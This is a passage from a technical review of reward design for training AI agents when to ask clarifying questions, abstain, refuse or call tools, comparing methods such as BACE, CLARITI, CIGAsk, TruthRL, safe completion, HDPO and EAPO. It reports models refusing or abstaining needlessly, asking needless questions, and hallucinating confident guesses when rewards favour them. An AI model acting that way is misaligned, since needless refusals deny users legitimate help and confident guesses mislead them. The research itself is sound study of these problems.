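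A right guess earns only 0.1 more than asking, while a wrong one earns 1.9 less. Normalisation gives these differences equal weight, so their effects cancel on average, and the reward does not help preserve the second question while guesses are rare. A run can then go either way by chance. Chance also matters more because GRPO made only 38 to 66 updates per run, presumably because the four attempts at most episodes earned identical rewards.

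Normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because ArCHer also stopped too early, usually one question short, and it doesn't compare attempts within a group. It was still improving when training ended, so it may have needed more time. Khebour and Krishnaswamy used the same penalty of 0.1 in every run, so their results don't show how much of the loss the penalty caused.

### Training only the choice to ask

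BACE (Belief-Aware Critic with Epistemic tracking) leaves the imitation model unchanged and trains a separate network, the *chooser*. At each turn, the imitation model writes one possible question and one possible answer. A program tracks which candidates still fit the user's replies. The chooser reads the conversation, the remaining candidates and some numbers calculated from them, such as how evenly the question would split them. It estimates the reward that the question and the answer would each lead to, and BACE uses the one with the higher estimate.

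Because reinforcement learning updates only the chooser, the cost of questions can't damage the model's ability to write them. The chooser learns by moving each estimate towards a target,

$$y=\tfrac12\big(r+\bar V(s')\big)+\tfrac12\,G$$

where *r* is the immediate reward, $\bar V(s')$ is the chooser's estimate of what the next situation is worth, and *G* is the total that the attempt went on to earn. A question brings an immediate −0.1, but it also gets credit for the correct answer that follows.

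BACE also makes sure that training includes both asking and answering, which ordinary GRPO does not. Before reinforcement learning, Khebour and Krishnaswamy played out both options at every step of 150 episodes and fitted the chooser to the results. During training, the chooser picked at random 15% of the time, and otherwise it favoured the better option without always taking it.

All five seeds finished with a reward of about 0.940, and in each, over 99% of decisions followed the rule of asking while more than one candidate remains. BACE was clearly better than GRPO and ArCHer on episodes that needed several questions, but its reward was almost the same as the imitation model's. A program also gave BACE, but not the other methods, a list of the remaining candidates. With a weaker imitation model that had never seen synthetic episodes, BACE reached 0.945, compared with 0.908 for that model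 alone, although the list may account for some of this gain too.

A separate chooser can still stop asking questions for a while. In one shorter run, its estimates for asking and answering became almost equal on ambiguous episodes. Over eight rounds of training, the share of ambiguous situations in which it asked fell from 95% to zero, climbed to 84%, fell to zero again and ended at 68%. The questions probably returned because the chooser kept trying both options. All five full-length runs settled on asking.

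### Rewards for better questions

A developer can reward good questions instead of penalising every question. Vijayvargiya and colleagues did this with CLARITI, a model with eight billion parameters, which they trained to ask questions about software bugs before a separate coding agent began work. They removed information from real bug reports, and GPT-5 played the user, answering from the complete report.

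| Who asked the questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI before reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, with the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions than GPT-5 and fixed about as many bugs (the difference is three out of 250). But reinforcement learning doubled the number of questions CLARITI asked, so the lower count isn't an example of training cutting needless questions.

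CLARITI's reward is the average of four scores for the set of questions. Three of them measure the share of questions that the bug report doesn't already answer, that aren't generic or repetitive, and that the user can answer. The fourth gives more weight to questions about the kinds of information that matter most for fixing bugs. If too many questions fail one test, the set earns nothing. The scores depend on the quality of the questions rather than their number, so three good questions can earn as much as one. After training, 26.4% of CLARITI's questions were about error messages and similar evidence, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's.

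Without the score for answerable questions, the fix rate fell to 24.4%, barely above the rate when no questions were asked. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute the drop to unanswerable questions cluttering the coding agent's instructions. This explanation seems incomplete, because the share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%, and GPT-5 Nano did much better with a share of 33.9%. Every report in the test was missing something, so the study doesn't show whether CLARITI would ask unnecessary questions when a user's report was complete.

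The reinforcement-learning version of SpeakRL has a similar gap. It rewards the model for marking its reasoning and question correctly, and for asking a question that another model scores highly. Success on booking tasks rose to 46.2%, about the same as with DPO, and conversations shortened from 8.12 turns to 5.82. Those turns include every exchange, so shorter conversations didn't necessarily contain fewer questions. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't penalise needless questions and that a model could learn to ask too many.

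The clearest test of asking on both kinds of request comes from CIGAsk, a method that Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tried on questions about financial tables. A user might ask for a figure without giving the year, for instance. The reward starts with the quality of the final answer and adds two terms. One depends on whether the dataset labels the request as ambiguous:

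| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

The other measures how much the user's reply helped. A fixed copy of the model calculates the probability of the correct answer $y^*$ with and without the reply, and the question earns 0.3 times

$$\mathrm{IG}=\log P(y^*\mid\text{with reply})-\log P(y^*\mid\text{without reply})$$

with limits of −0.5 and 2.0 on IG. Removing each term from the training of a seven-billion-parameter model gave these results:

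| Reward | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CIGAsk | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| Without the information term | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Without the ambiguity term | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Answer quality only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |

In the bottom row, asking carried no penalty, yet the model asked on fewer than one in ten ambiguous requests. This low rate isn't extinction, because the model had asked on none before reinforcement learning. Removing a penalty may therefore not be enough to produce a behaviour that the model rarely tries. The ambiguity term made the largest difference, because it also penalised failing to ask when a question was needed.

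CIGAsk still asks too often. Only 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, and at that rate about six in ten of its questions would go to users whose requests were clear. The information term probably causes some of these questions, since without it the method asked about a smaller share of clear requests. All the results come from a single seed, and the method needs a label for every training request.

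The reward in *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) penalises failing to ask even more heavily. The training requests lack necessary details or contain false claims, and each comes with a checklist of what the model should ask about or correct. The model loses 2 points if it answers before the last turn and 0.8 if it asks a question that addresses nothing on the list. It earns 0.8 for a question that addresses some of the list and 1 for a question that covers everything. On the last turn, it earns 1 for a correct answer, loses 1 for a wrong one and loses 2 for asking yet another question, so it can't gain by asking forever.

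These rewards treat silence and needless questions very differently:

| Method | Effect of skipping a needed question | Effect of a needless question |
|---|---|---|
| Khebour and Krishnaswamy | Risk of a wrong answer (−1) | −0.1 |
| CLARITI | No separate charge | Lowers the average quality |
| SpeakRL | Loses the credit for a good question | No charge |
| CIGAsk | −0.3, and a worse answer | −0.3 |
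| Zhao and colleagues | −2 for answering early | −0.8 |

### Requests for a person's help

The penalty on interventions that Min and colleagues tuned applied to help from another model. Jiang, Paris and colleagues studied requests to people in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026). Twenty participants each supervised a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while checking photographs of objects it had found. When the robot got stuck, the participant could set a point on the map for it to walk to. Each person did three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts from a fixed rule, and one with alerts from a learned policy. The fixed rule requested help when the robot had hardly moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10.

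The learned policy came from 134 simulated missions. Its reward depends on what follows a request. If a person steps in and the robot explores more ground, the request earns

$$1+10\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

where Δ is the additional area. This is always between 6 and 11 points. Help that achieves nothing loses 1 point, as does an unanswered request when the robot then makes progress by itself. If nobody answers and the robot stays stuck, the request earns 1 point, because the robot was right to ask. With so much to gain from a useful request and so little to lose from a useless one, this reward gives the robot little reason to stop asking.

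| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Reported workload, out of 100 | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Roughly estimated by multiplying the averages, successful alerts fell from about 8 per session to 7, while unsuccessful ones fell from about 9 to 4. Most of the reduction therefore came from alerts that hadn't helped, and the larger area explored suggests that the robot wasn't often left stranded. However, Jiang and colleagues didn't count how often it needed help and failed to ask, and participants could step in without an alert, which would hide some of those failures.

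Anthropic found that across 500,000 sessions of everyday use, its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons the agent stopped. The most common was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%). Clarifying a vague or incomplete request accounted for 13%, and seeking approval before an action for 11%.

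Asking more on harder tasks suggests that the agent has some sense of when it needs help. Anthropic cautions that Claude may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the figures. The data also leaves out cases in which the agent should have asked but carried on. Neither these figures nor the experiments above isolate the effect of penalising requests for human help in a deployed model. That would require comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with the penalty and one without, on tasks the agent can't safely continue alone.

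## What happens to refusals and to "I don't know"?

An agent that can't find an answer and has nobody to ask can still decline to give one. Language models decline for two reasons. In *abstention*, the model doesn't know the answer or the question has none, as when a maths problem leaves out a number. In a *safety refusal*, the model could do what the user asks but shouldn't, because it would help someone do harm. A model can also decline needlessly, by saying "I don't know" to a question it would have got right or by refusing to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program.

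### How a zero becomes a penalty

Suppose a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" earns nothing but carries no explicit penalty. On a hard question, eight attempts under GRPO produce one lucky correct guess, three wrong answers and four abstentions. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65, and each abstention gets

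$$\frac{0-0.125}{0.331}\approx-0.38$$

The three wrong answers get −0.38 as well, so training discourages admitting ignorance exactly as much as making something up.

If none of the guesses had been right, all eight attempts would have scored 0 and the group would have had no effect. No group can make abstention more likely under this grading, because abstaining always earns the lowest score. If each guess has a one in ten chance of being right, about 34% of groups with four guesses will include a right one and so make abstention less likely. The rest will have no effect on it.

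Abstaining also never raises the expected reward, because a model with probability *p* of being right earns *p* on average by answering and 0 by abstaining. If a wrong answer loses a point, the model should abstain when it is less than 50% sure, which is the threshold λ/(1 + λ) from the earlier test of stated confidence with λ = 1. With this penalty, each abstention's advantage in the group of eight rises from −0.38 to +0.38. The wrong answers fall to −1.13, and the lucky guess still has the highest advantage, at +1.89.

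*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) attributes the persistence of hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods, to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text but learns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, unreliably. If a fifth of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, a model with well-calibrated probabilities will get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know" to those questions, but the usual grading rewards guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

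"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that adding more tests for hallucination is unlikely to help while the main benchmarks reward guessing. It proposes stating a confidence target *t* in the prompt and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. This applies the same threshold rule in reverse, setting the penalty from the threshold. Since current models adjust too little when a prompt states the penalty, developers would probably have to use such scoring in training as well.

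### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how much a 0-or-1 reward reduces abstention. They trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition maths problems, all of which had answers. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know.

They then tested the models on three sets of questions without answers: 600 maths word problems, 246 altered competition problems and 1,032 factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. After training, the models declined to answer between 0% and 16% of each set. The models had not often declined before training either, though Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate on the word problems fell from 30% to 8%.

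In one altered problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, leaving an average of 35 7/17. In the original problem, the numbers start at 1, and without that detail many answers are possible. The trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Shi and colleagues repeated the training after replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a point. The table compares ordinary training with this version. The last row is an average over five sets of solvable maths problems.

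| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined, word problems | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 79% | 0% → 4% |
| Declined, altered competition problems | 1% → 73% | 2% → 90% | 0% → 75% | 0% → 1% |
| Declined, factual questions | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 1% → 70% | 16% → 35% |
| Accuracy on solvable problems | 52.8% → 50.0% | 53.4% → 49.8% | 33.8% → 31.8% | 49.4% → 47.2% |

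Three models recovered but lost 2.0 to 3.6 points of accuracy. The small maths model lost 2.2 points and still almost never declined a maths problem. It declined about 90% of the unanswerable questions only once 30% of the problems were unanswerable. Replacing 1% of the problems had little effect on any model, and replacing half of them lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by about 10 points.

The recovery on factual questions is hard to interpret. All the solvable test problems were mathematical, so a model that had learned to decline every factual question would have scored 100% on that row. The training data also had flaws, because OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable problems and two of the researchers judged only about 87% of a sample valid. Some of the rest probably rewarded the model for declining a problem it could have solved.

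Adding unanswerable questions to the training data doesn't always restore abstention. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer factual questions with a search tool, and made up to 30% of the training questions unanswerable. One version, which had first imitated 5,000 examples from a stronger model, never declined more than 1.8% of the test questions, although it got over 40% wrong. Another version, without the imitation stage, declined 52.2% when 30% of its training questions were unanswerable, and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%.

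All the test questions had answers, so these figures don't show whether the first agent could recognise an unanswerable question. They do suggest that learning to spot unanswerable questions doesn't necessarily teach an agent to admit when it has failed to find an answer that exists.

### What should "I don't know" earn?

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) varied the reward for abstaining. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave it retrieved documents to help it answer. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1. If abstaining scores *a*, it has a higher expected reward than answering when the model's confidence in its answer is below (1 + *a*)/2.

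| Reward for abstaining | Abstaining pays below | Abstained | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 7.7% | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| −1 | never | 0.2% | 39.5% | 60.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% confidence | 15.4% | 26.9% | 57.7% |
| 0 | 50% confidence | 24.0% | 19.4% | 56.6% |
| +0.5 | 75% confidence | 33.7% | 15.8% | 50.5% |

Abstention almost disappeared when it was penalised as much as a wrong answer. When the penalty was half a point, abstention instead became twice as common as before training. The effect depends on the gap between the reward for abstaining and the reward for being wrong.

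In the table, raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and correct answers by 1.1. Raising it again to +0.5 cut wrong answers by 3.6 points and correct answers by 6.1, so most of the additional abstentions at that step replaced correct answers.

On other question sets, a reward of 0 for abstaining reduced correct answers more. Averaged over four benchmarks, the model trained with this reward answered 44.4% of questions correctly and 18.8% wrongly, while the model that lost a point for abstaining answered 52.2% correctly and 47.7% wrongly. On MuSiQue, the first model answered 15.0% correctly and the second 26.1%. But on CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the first model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the second hallucinated on nearly all of them. The CRAG comparison comes close to measuring needed-use recall.

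Training a model to imitate "I don't know" answers can make it abstain far too often. Wei and colleagues also tested R-Tuning, which finds questions that a model fails to answer correctly in 256 attempts and fine-tunes it to answer "I don't know" to them. After R-Tuning on CRAG, the model declined 91.3% of grade-school maths problems and solved 2.4%, whereas the original model solved 83.0%. Fine-tuning on CRAG's correct answers alone also reduced the share solved, to 16.3%, so the "I don't know" examples caused only part of the drop.

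*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the incentive to abstain for each question. It adds $1-2\hat p$ to each abstention's advantage, where $\hat p$ is the share of the group's answers that are correct, not counting abstentions. In the group of eight, one of the four answers is correct, so an abstention's advantage rises from +0.38 to +0.88. If three of the four had been correct, it would have fallen from −0.38 to −0.88.

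The adjustment comes after group normalisation so that it doesn't affect the other attempts. If Pan and colleagues had instead raised the reward for abstaining to 0.5 in the group of eight, the lucky guess's advantage would have dropped from 1.89 to 1.26. When they tried changing the reward directly, average accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

The TIAR paper criticises the +1, 0 and −1 reward for fixing the threshold at 50% whatever the question's difficulty. TIAR's adjustment has the same threshold, because $1-2\hat p$ also changes sign at 50%. It only strengthens the incentive on either side of that threshold. In a single training run, TIAR had a better abstention score than the plain reward on 17 of 31 datasets, which could easily be chance.

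Rewarding abstention can also make an agent stop answering almost entirely. Zhang and colleagues gave their search agent a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining. With these rewards, the agent should answer whenever it is more than 5% confident. But the version without the imitation stage ended up declining 99.9% of questions. The same version had reached 49.3% accuracy when there was no reward for abstaining.

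Group normalisation probably explains this collapse. Early in training, most answers are wrong. If seven attempts fail and one abstains, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a correct answer would get in its place. The version that was first trained by imitation could already answer many questions, and with a reward of 0.2 for abstaining it declined only 23.9% of questions.

Zhang and colleagues' own method sets the reward for each question according to how often an earlier version of the agent answered it correctly. It also adjusts the reward when the agent abstains more or less often than those success rates predict. At the method's best setting, the agent with the imitation stage answered 52.9% of questions correctly and 27.9% wrongly. A fixed reward of 0.2 gave almost the same share of wrong answers (27.3%) but fewer correct ones (48.8%).

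### Penalising only the needless "I don't know"

A developer who knows which training questions have answers can penalise "I don't know" on only those questions. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) did this in *Abstain-R1*, where they used reinforcement learning to train a three-billion-parameter model on maths problems, 30% of which were unanswerable. On an answerable problem, the model receives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a penalty for "I don't know". On an unanswerable problem, it receives 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what is missing.

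| Training | Declined, no answer exists | Declined, answer exists | Accuracy when an answer exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |
| No penalty | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 63.9% | 22.8% | 57.1% |
| Penalty of 1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |

The untrained model declined answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones. The model trained without unanswerable questions almost stopped declining, even on questions it should have declined, but it had the highest accuracy by about ten points.

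A penalty of 1 reduced needed abstentions from 82.4% to 68.1%, even though the penalty never applied to an unanswerable question. Needless abstentions fell from 36.2% to 20.4%. The odds of declining fell by a factor of about 2.2 in both cases. The toy model with shared parameters would behave this way if *b* fell and *w* stayed the same, because it would decline less often everywhere but get no better at telling when it should. The close match between the two factors may be partly luck, since the results for the two penalties suggest that runs vary by several percentage points.

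Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, found a similar trade-off using questions about Minecraft, a video game that regularly gains new items. Models could search the game's wiki as it stood in March 2025. This version contained the answers to 700 questions, and another 300 were about later additions to the game.

Trust-Align 3B, a model tuned to abstain, correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it started from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Trust-Align 7B and Abstain-R1 also abstained correctly more often, but attempted fewer answerable questions and were less accurate in their answers. Thakur and colleagues compared the three with 40 configurations of other models, which showed a trade-off between abstaining correctly and attempting answerable questions. All three were on or near that trade-off, and none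 clearly improved on it. These are all small models, and the test of Abstain-R1 used a different prompt format from its baseline, so other kinds of abstention training might do better.

The results depend on what counts as abstention. When asked how many armour points copper horse armour provides in Minecraft, Qwen3 32B replied that the game has no such item, so it would provide 0. Minecraft added the item after the wiki's cut-off date. Thakur and colleagues count this reply as a failure because the model had no basis for saying that the item didn't exist.

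Without access to the wiki, turning on extended reasoning significantly reduced correct abstention in 8 of 13 models and increased it in none. When a model stopped abstaining, it most often gave a denial like Qwen's instead. With the wiki available, neither larger nor newer models were significantly better at abstaining.

### Making safety refusals more helpful

To tell whether training has removed only needless safety refusals, a developer needs to measure refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests separately. If both rates fall, the model may have become more compliant overall.

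Training a model to classify each request as acceptable or unacceptable makes both refusal and compliance sensitive to wording. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question but flatly refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information. They propose judging the response instead of the request. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move in this direction, with models explaining their refusals and offering safer alternatives.

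The method, *safe completion*, gives each response a reward of

$$r=h\times s$$

where *h* measures helpfulness and *s* measures safety, both from 0 to 1. A seriously unsafe response earns 0 however helpful it is, just as a wrong answer earns 0 under OTC however few tools the agent uses. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it earns little even when the model is right to refuse. An explanation and a safe alternative earn more. The reward therefore discourages bare refusals without directly rewarding the model for giving out harmful information.

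Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. It improved safety on *dual-use* requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious requests. Helpfulness, measured only on safe responses, rose slightly for harmless and dual-use requests. For malicious requests, it rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, mostly because explanations and alternatives replaced bare refusals.

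Human reviewers, who hadn't seen OpenAI's safety rules, compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's more helpful in 30%, and the rest were ties.

One result does suggest a loss of needed refusals. On malicious requests about illicit behaviour, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the one trained to refuse. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less serious, and the safe-completion model's unsafe responses tended to be less harmful overall.

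The reward itself could produce such failures, because multiplying helpfulness by safety can favour an answer with a small violation if it is helpful enough. In an invented example, a partly unsafe answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety earns 0.54, while a safe answer that scores 0.5 and 1 earns 0.50.

The study reports safety and helpfulness, but not how often each model refused. Safety is arguably the better measure here, because a model can withhold dangerous details while answering part of a request.

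### When training to refuse reduces refusals

A model can refuse fewer unsafe requests even when developers are training it to refuse more. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and training favoured a refusal over a response that complied. If both were refusals, a separate model chose the better one.

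| Model | Refused before training | Refused after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |

These figures are for the requests used in training, and refusals fell by similar amounts on new ones. The cause lies in what DPO optimises. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

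where σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly training responds to the difference. The loss depends only on the gap between the two terms, so it can improve while both responses become less likely.

Suppose a model gives one refusal 40% of the time, a slightly worse refusal 40% of the time, and complies otherwise. If training lowers the better refusal to 30% and the worse one to 3%, the gap between them has widened as intended, but the model now refuses 33% of the time instead of 80%. Razin and colleagues call the fall in the preferred response's probability, here from 40% to 30%, *likelihood displacement*.

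The drop in refusals is most severe when the model represents the preferred and rejected responses in similar ways, because lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the preferred one. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so rejecting the clumsier one partly penalised refusing, even though the preferred response was also a refusal. Training only on pairs in which both responses complied caused a similar drop.

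Razin and colleagues prevented the drop by keeping only the 5% of pairs whose two responses the model represented most differently, and refusal rates then rose. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards imitating the preferred response also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. The researchers don't claim that the problem is universal, and developers have used DPO successfully in many other settings.

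## Which penalties cut needless uses and spare needed ones?

The experiments described so far used different penalties on different tasks, so the penalties are hard to compare. It helps to apply each one to the same group of attempts. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a hard question. Five use no tool and fail. One calls a tool once and succeeds, one calls it three times and succeeds, and one calls it once and fails. Only attempts that used the tool succeeded, so training should make the agent more likely to use it.

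If GRPO rewards only correctness, the two correct attempts get an advantage of +1.73 and the six wrong ones get −0.58. Subtracting a flat cost of 0.5 per call changes this:

| Attempt | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool, wrong | 5 | 0 | +0.21 |
| One call, correct | 1 | 0.5 | +1.88 |
| Three calls, correct | 1 | −0.5 | −1.46 |
| One call, wrong | 1 | −0.5 | −1.46 |

The failed guesses now have a positive advantage, so training teaches the agent to avoid the tool on a question that only the tool has solved. In this group, that happens at any penalty above 0.4 per call, because the five calls then lose more reward than the two correct answers add. A lower penalty would be safe here, but a developer can't set a separate penalty by hand for every question. The alternatives below use extra information to decide when to penalise a call.

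### Charging only correct attempts

OTC and AdaTIR already give a wrong answer no credit for economy. Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, go further and compare each correct attempt's economy only with that of other correct attempts. Their method is called Hierarchical Decoupled Policy Optimization (HDPO). A correct attempt with $T_i$ calls earns an economy reward of

$$R_i^{\text{tool}}=\frac{1}{T_i+1}$$

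which is 1 for no calls, 0.5 for one and 0.25 for three. If *Q* is the set of correct attempts in the group, the advantage for economy is

$$A_i^{\text{tool}}=\frac{R_i^{\text{tool}}-\mathrm{mean}_Q(R^{\text{tool}})}{\mathrm{std}_Q(R^{\text{tool}})}$$

Wrong attempts get zero, and so does every attempt if fewer than two are correct. HDPO computes the advantage for accuracy separately, over the whole group, and combines the two only in the final loss:

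$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}(A^{\text{acc}})+0.15\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}(A^{\text{tool}})$$

In the group of eight, the economy advantages are +1 for the correct attempt with one call and −1 for the correct attempt with three. Multiplying these by 0.15 and adding them to the accuracy advantages gives +1.88 and +1.58, while every wrong attempt stays at −0.58. HDPO therefore rewards one call more than three, but it does not push the model towards zero calls, because every correct attempt used the tool.

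Normalising the two rewards separately also limits how strongly the penalty can affect training. If every attempt at an easy task succeeds and half of them make one call, ordinary GRPO turns even a tiny penalty into advantages of −1 and +1, while HDPO's would be −0.15 and +0.15. Yan and colleagues emphasise the opposite problem, that a mild penalty has little effect when correctness varies much more than the number of calls. That would have been the more common problem in their training, at least at first, because they used only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

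They used HDPO to train Metis, an agent based on Qwen3-VL-8B that can run code on images and search the web. Tool use fell from 98% under ordinary GRPO to 2%. They also varied the weight on economy:

| Weight on economy | V* | HRBench-4K | HRBench-8K | CharXiv, reasoning | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary GRPO) | 88.7% | 81.0% | 79.2% | 51.0% | 76.9% |
| 0.10 | 88.0% | 83.5% | 81.0% | 52.7% | 77.4% |
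| 0.15 | 91.1% | 83.5% | 82.0% | 54.1% | 78.0% |
| 0.20 | 87.4% | 82.5% | 80.5% | 51.5% | 77.2% |

It's somewhat reassuring that accuracy rose at a weight of 0.15. V* and the two HRBench tests consist of questions about small details in large images, where cropping ought to help most. But a model can get better at answering without a tool while it stops making calls it still needs, as Ma and colleagues found, and Yan and colleagues don't measure accuracy separately on questions that Metis fails without tools. The 2% figure doesn't show whether Metis lost needed calls either, because the right rate depends on how many of the questions need a tool. Tool use didn't disappear entirely. In a few examples that Yan and colleagues selected, Metis calls tools sensibly, for instance to enlarge part of a crowded chart and to search for the width of the inner chamber of Cyrus the Great's tomb.

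All five scores were lower at a weight of 0.20 than at 0.15, which Yan and colleagues attribute to the loss of useful calls. They may be right, but the V* scores fall, rise and fall again as the weight increases, which suggests that separate runs differ by a few points even at the same weight. At 0.20, four of the five scores were still higher than with ordinary GRPO.

HDPO's weakness is that it can reward a lucky guess more than a correct attempt that used a tool. If one of the five attempts without a tool had happened to be right, it would have been the correct attempt with the fewest tool calls and would have received the highest advantage, +1.49, compared with +1.25 for the correct attempt with one call. The four failed guesses would still have received −0.77 each, so training would have favoured using the tool overall.

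The risk is greater when a tool only sometimes helps. Suppose one call raises the chance of success from 80% to 90%, and groups are very large. The table shows how strongly each part of HDPO favours calling the tool, measured as the gap in average advantage between attempts that call it and attempts that don't.

| Share of attempts that call the tool | Accuracy | Economy, after weighting | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
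| 50% | +0.28 | −0.25 | +0.03 |
| 10% | +0.25 | −0.42 | −0.17 |

When few correct attempts use the tool, their economy rewards fall more standard deviations below the mean, so the penalty on them grows. In this example, once fewer than about a third of attempts use the tool, calls become rarer, which strengthens the penalty and makes them rarer still. HDPO can therefore eliminate a moderately useful behaviour, even though it never rewards wrong answers for economy. Lee and colleagues also saw collapses when they rewarded brevity in correct answers, which is another reason not to assume that withholding this reward from wrong answers is enough.

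### Comparing with attempts made without the tool

HDPO can detect that a question is solvable without a tool only if the agent happens to try it without one, which agents may rarely do after training with tools. Efficient Agentic Policy Optimization (EAPO), the method in *Learning When Not to Act*, ensures that attempts with and without tools can be compared. It runs at least two of the 16 attempts at each question with a prompt that forbids tools, and the software blocks any tool call the agent still makes.

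EAPO then finds $c_{\min}$, the smallest number of calls in any correct attempt, and gives an attempt with $c_i$ calls an efficiency score of

$$\varepsilon_i=e^{-\beta(c_i-c_{\min})}$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty (1 in the main experiments). Attempts without tools always score 1. If *d* is the share of attempts that fail, the reward becomes

$$\tilde R_i=\big[d+(1-d)\,\varepsilon_i\big]R_i$$

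The harder the question, the less the number of calls matters.

In the group of eight, *d* is 0.75 and $c_{\min}$ is 1. The correct attempt with one call keeps its full reward, and the one with three calls gets 0.78. Their advantages are +1.99 and +1.44, and the wrong attempts get −0.57, so training favours using the tool, as it does with HDPO.

Most of the protection for needed calls comes from $c_{\min}$ rather than the difficulty weighting, because *d* counts attempts with and without the tool together. Suppose 14 of 16 attempts make one call each and succeed, while the other two make no calls and fail. Only an eighth of the attempts failed, so EAPO treats the question as easy. It still doesn't penalise the single call, because every correct attempt made one.

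But if one of the two guesses is right, $c_{\min}$ drops to 0, and the reward for each of the 14 falls from 1 to 0.41. On a question where guesses are right half the time, as in the two-folder example, the advantages slightly favour guessing on average, even though the tool always works. The effect on the agent may be weaker than this implies, because the guesses come from a prompt that forbids tools, so reinforcing them may partly teach the agent to obey that prompt.

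The paper compares EAPO with ordinary GRPO on three models. Mathematics scores are the percentage of problems solved. Search scores are F1, which measures how closely an answer's words match the reference answer.

| Model and task | Score, GRPO | Score, EAPO | Calls, GRPO | Calls, EAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 51.7 | 55.0 | 1.13 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, search | 36.3 | 42.9 | 2.54 | 2.01 |
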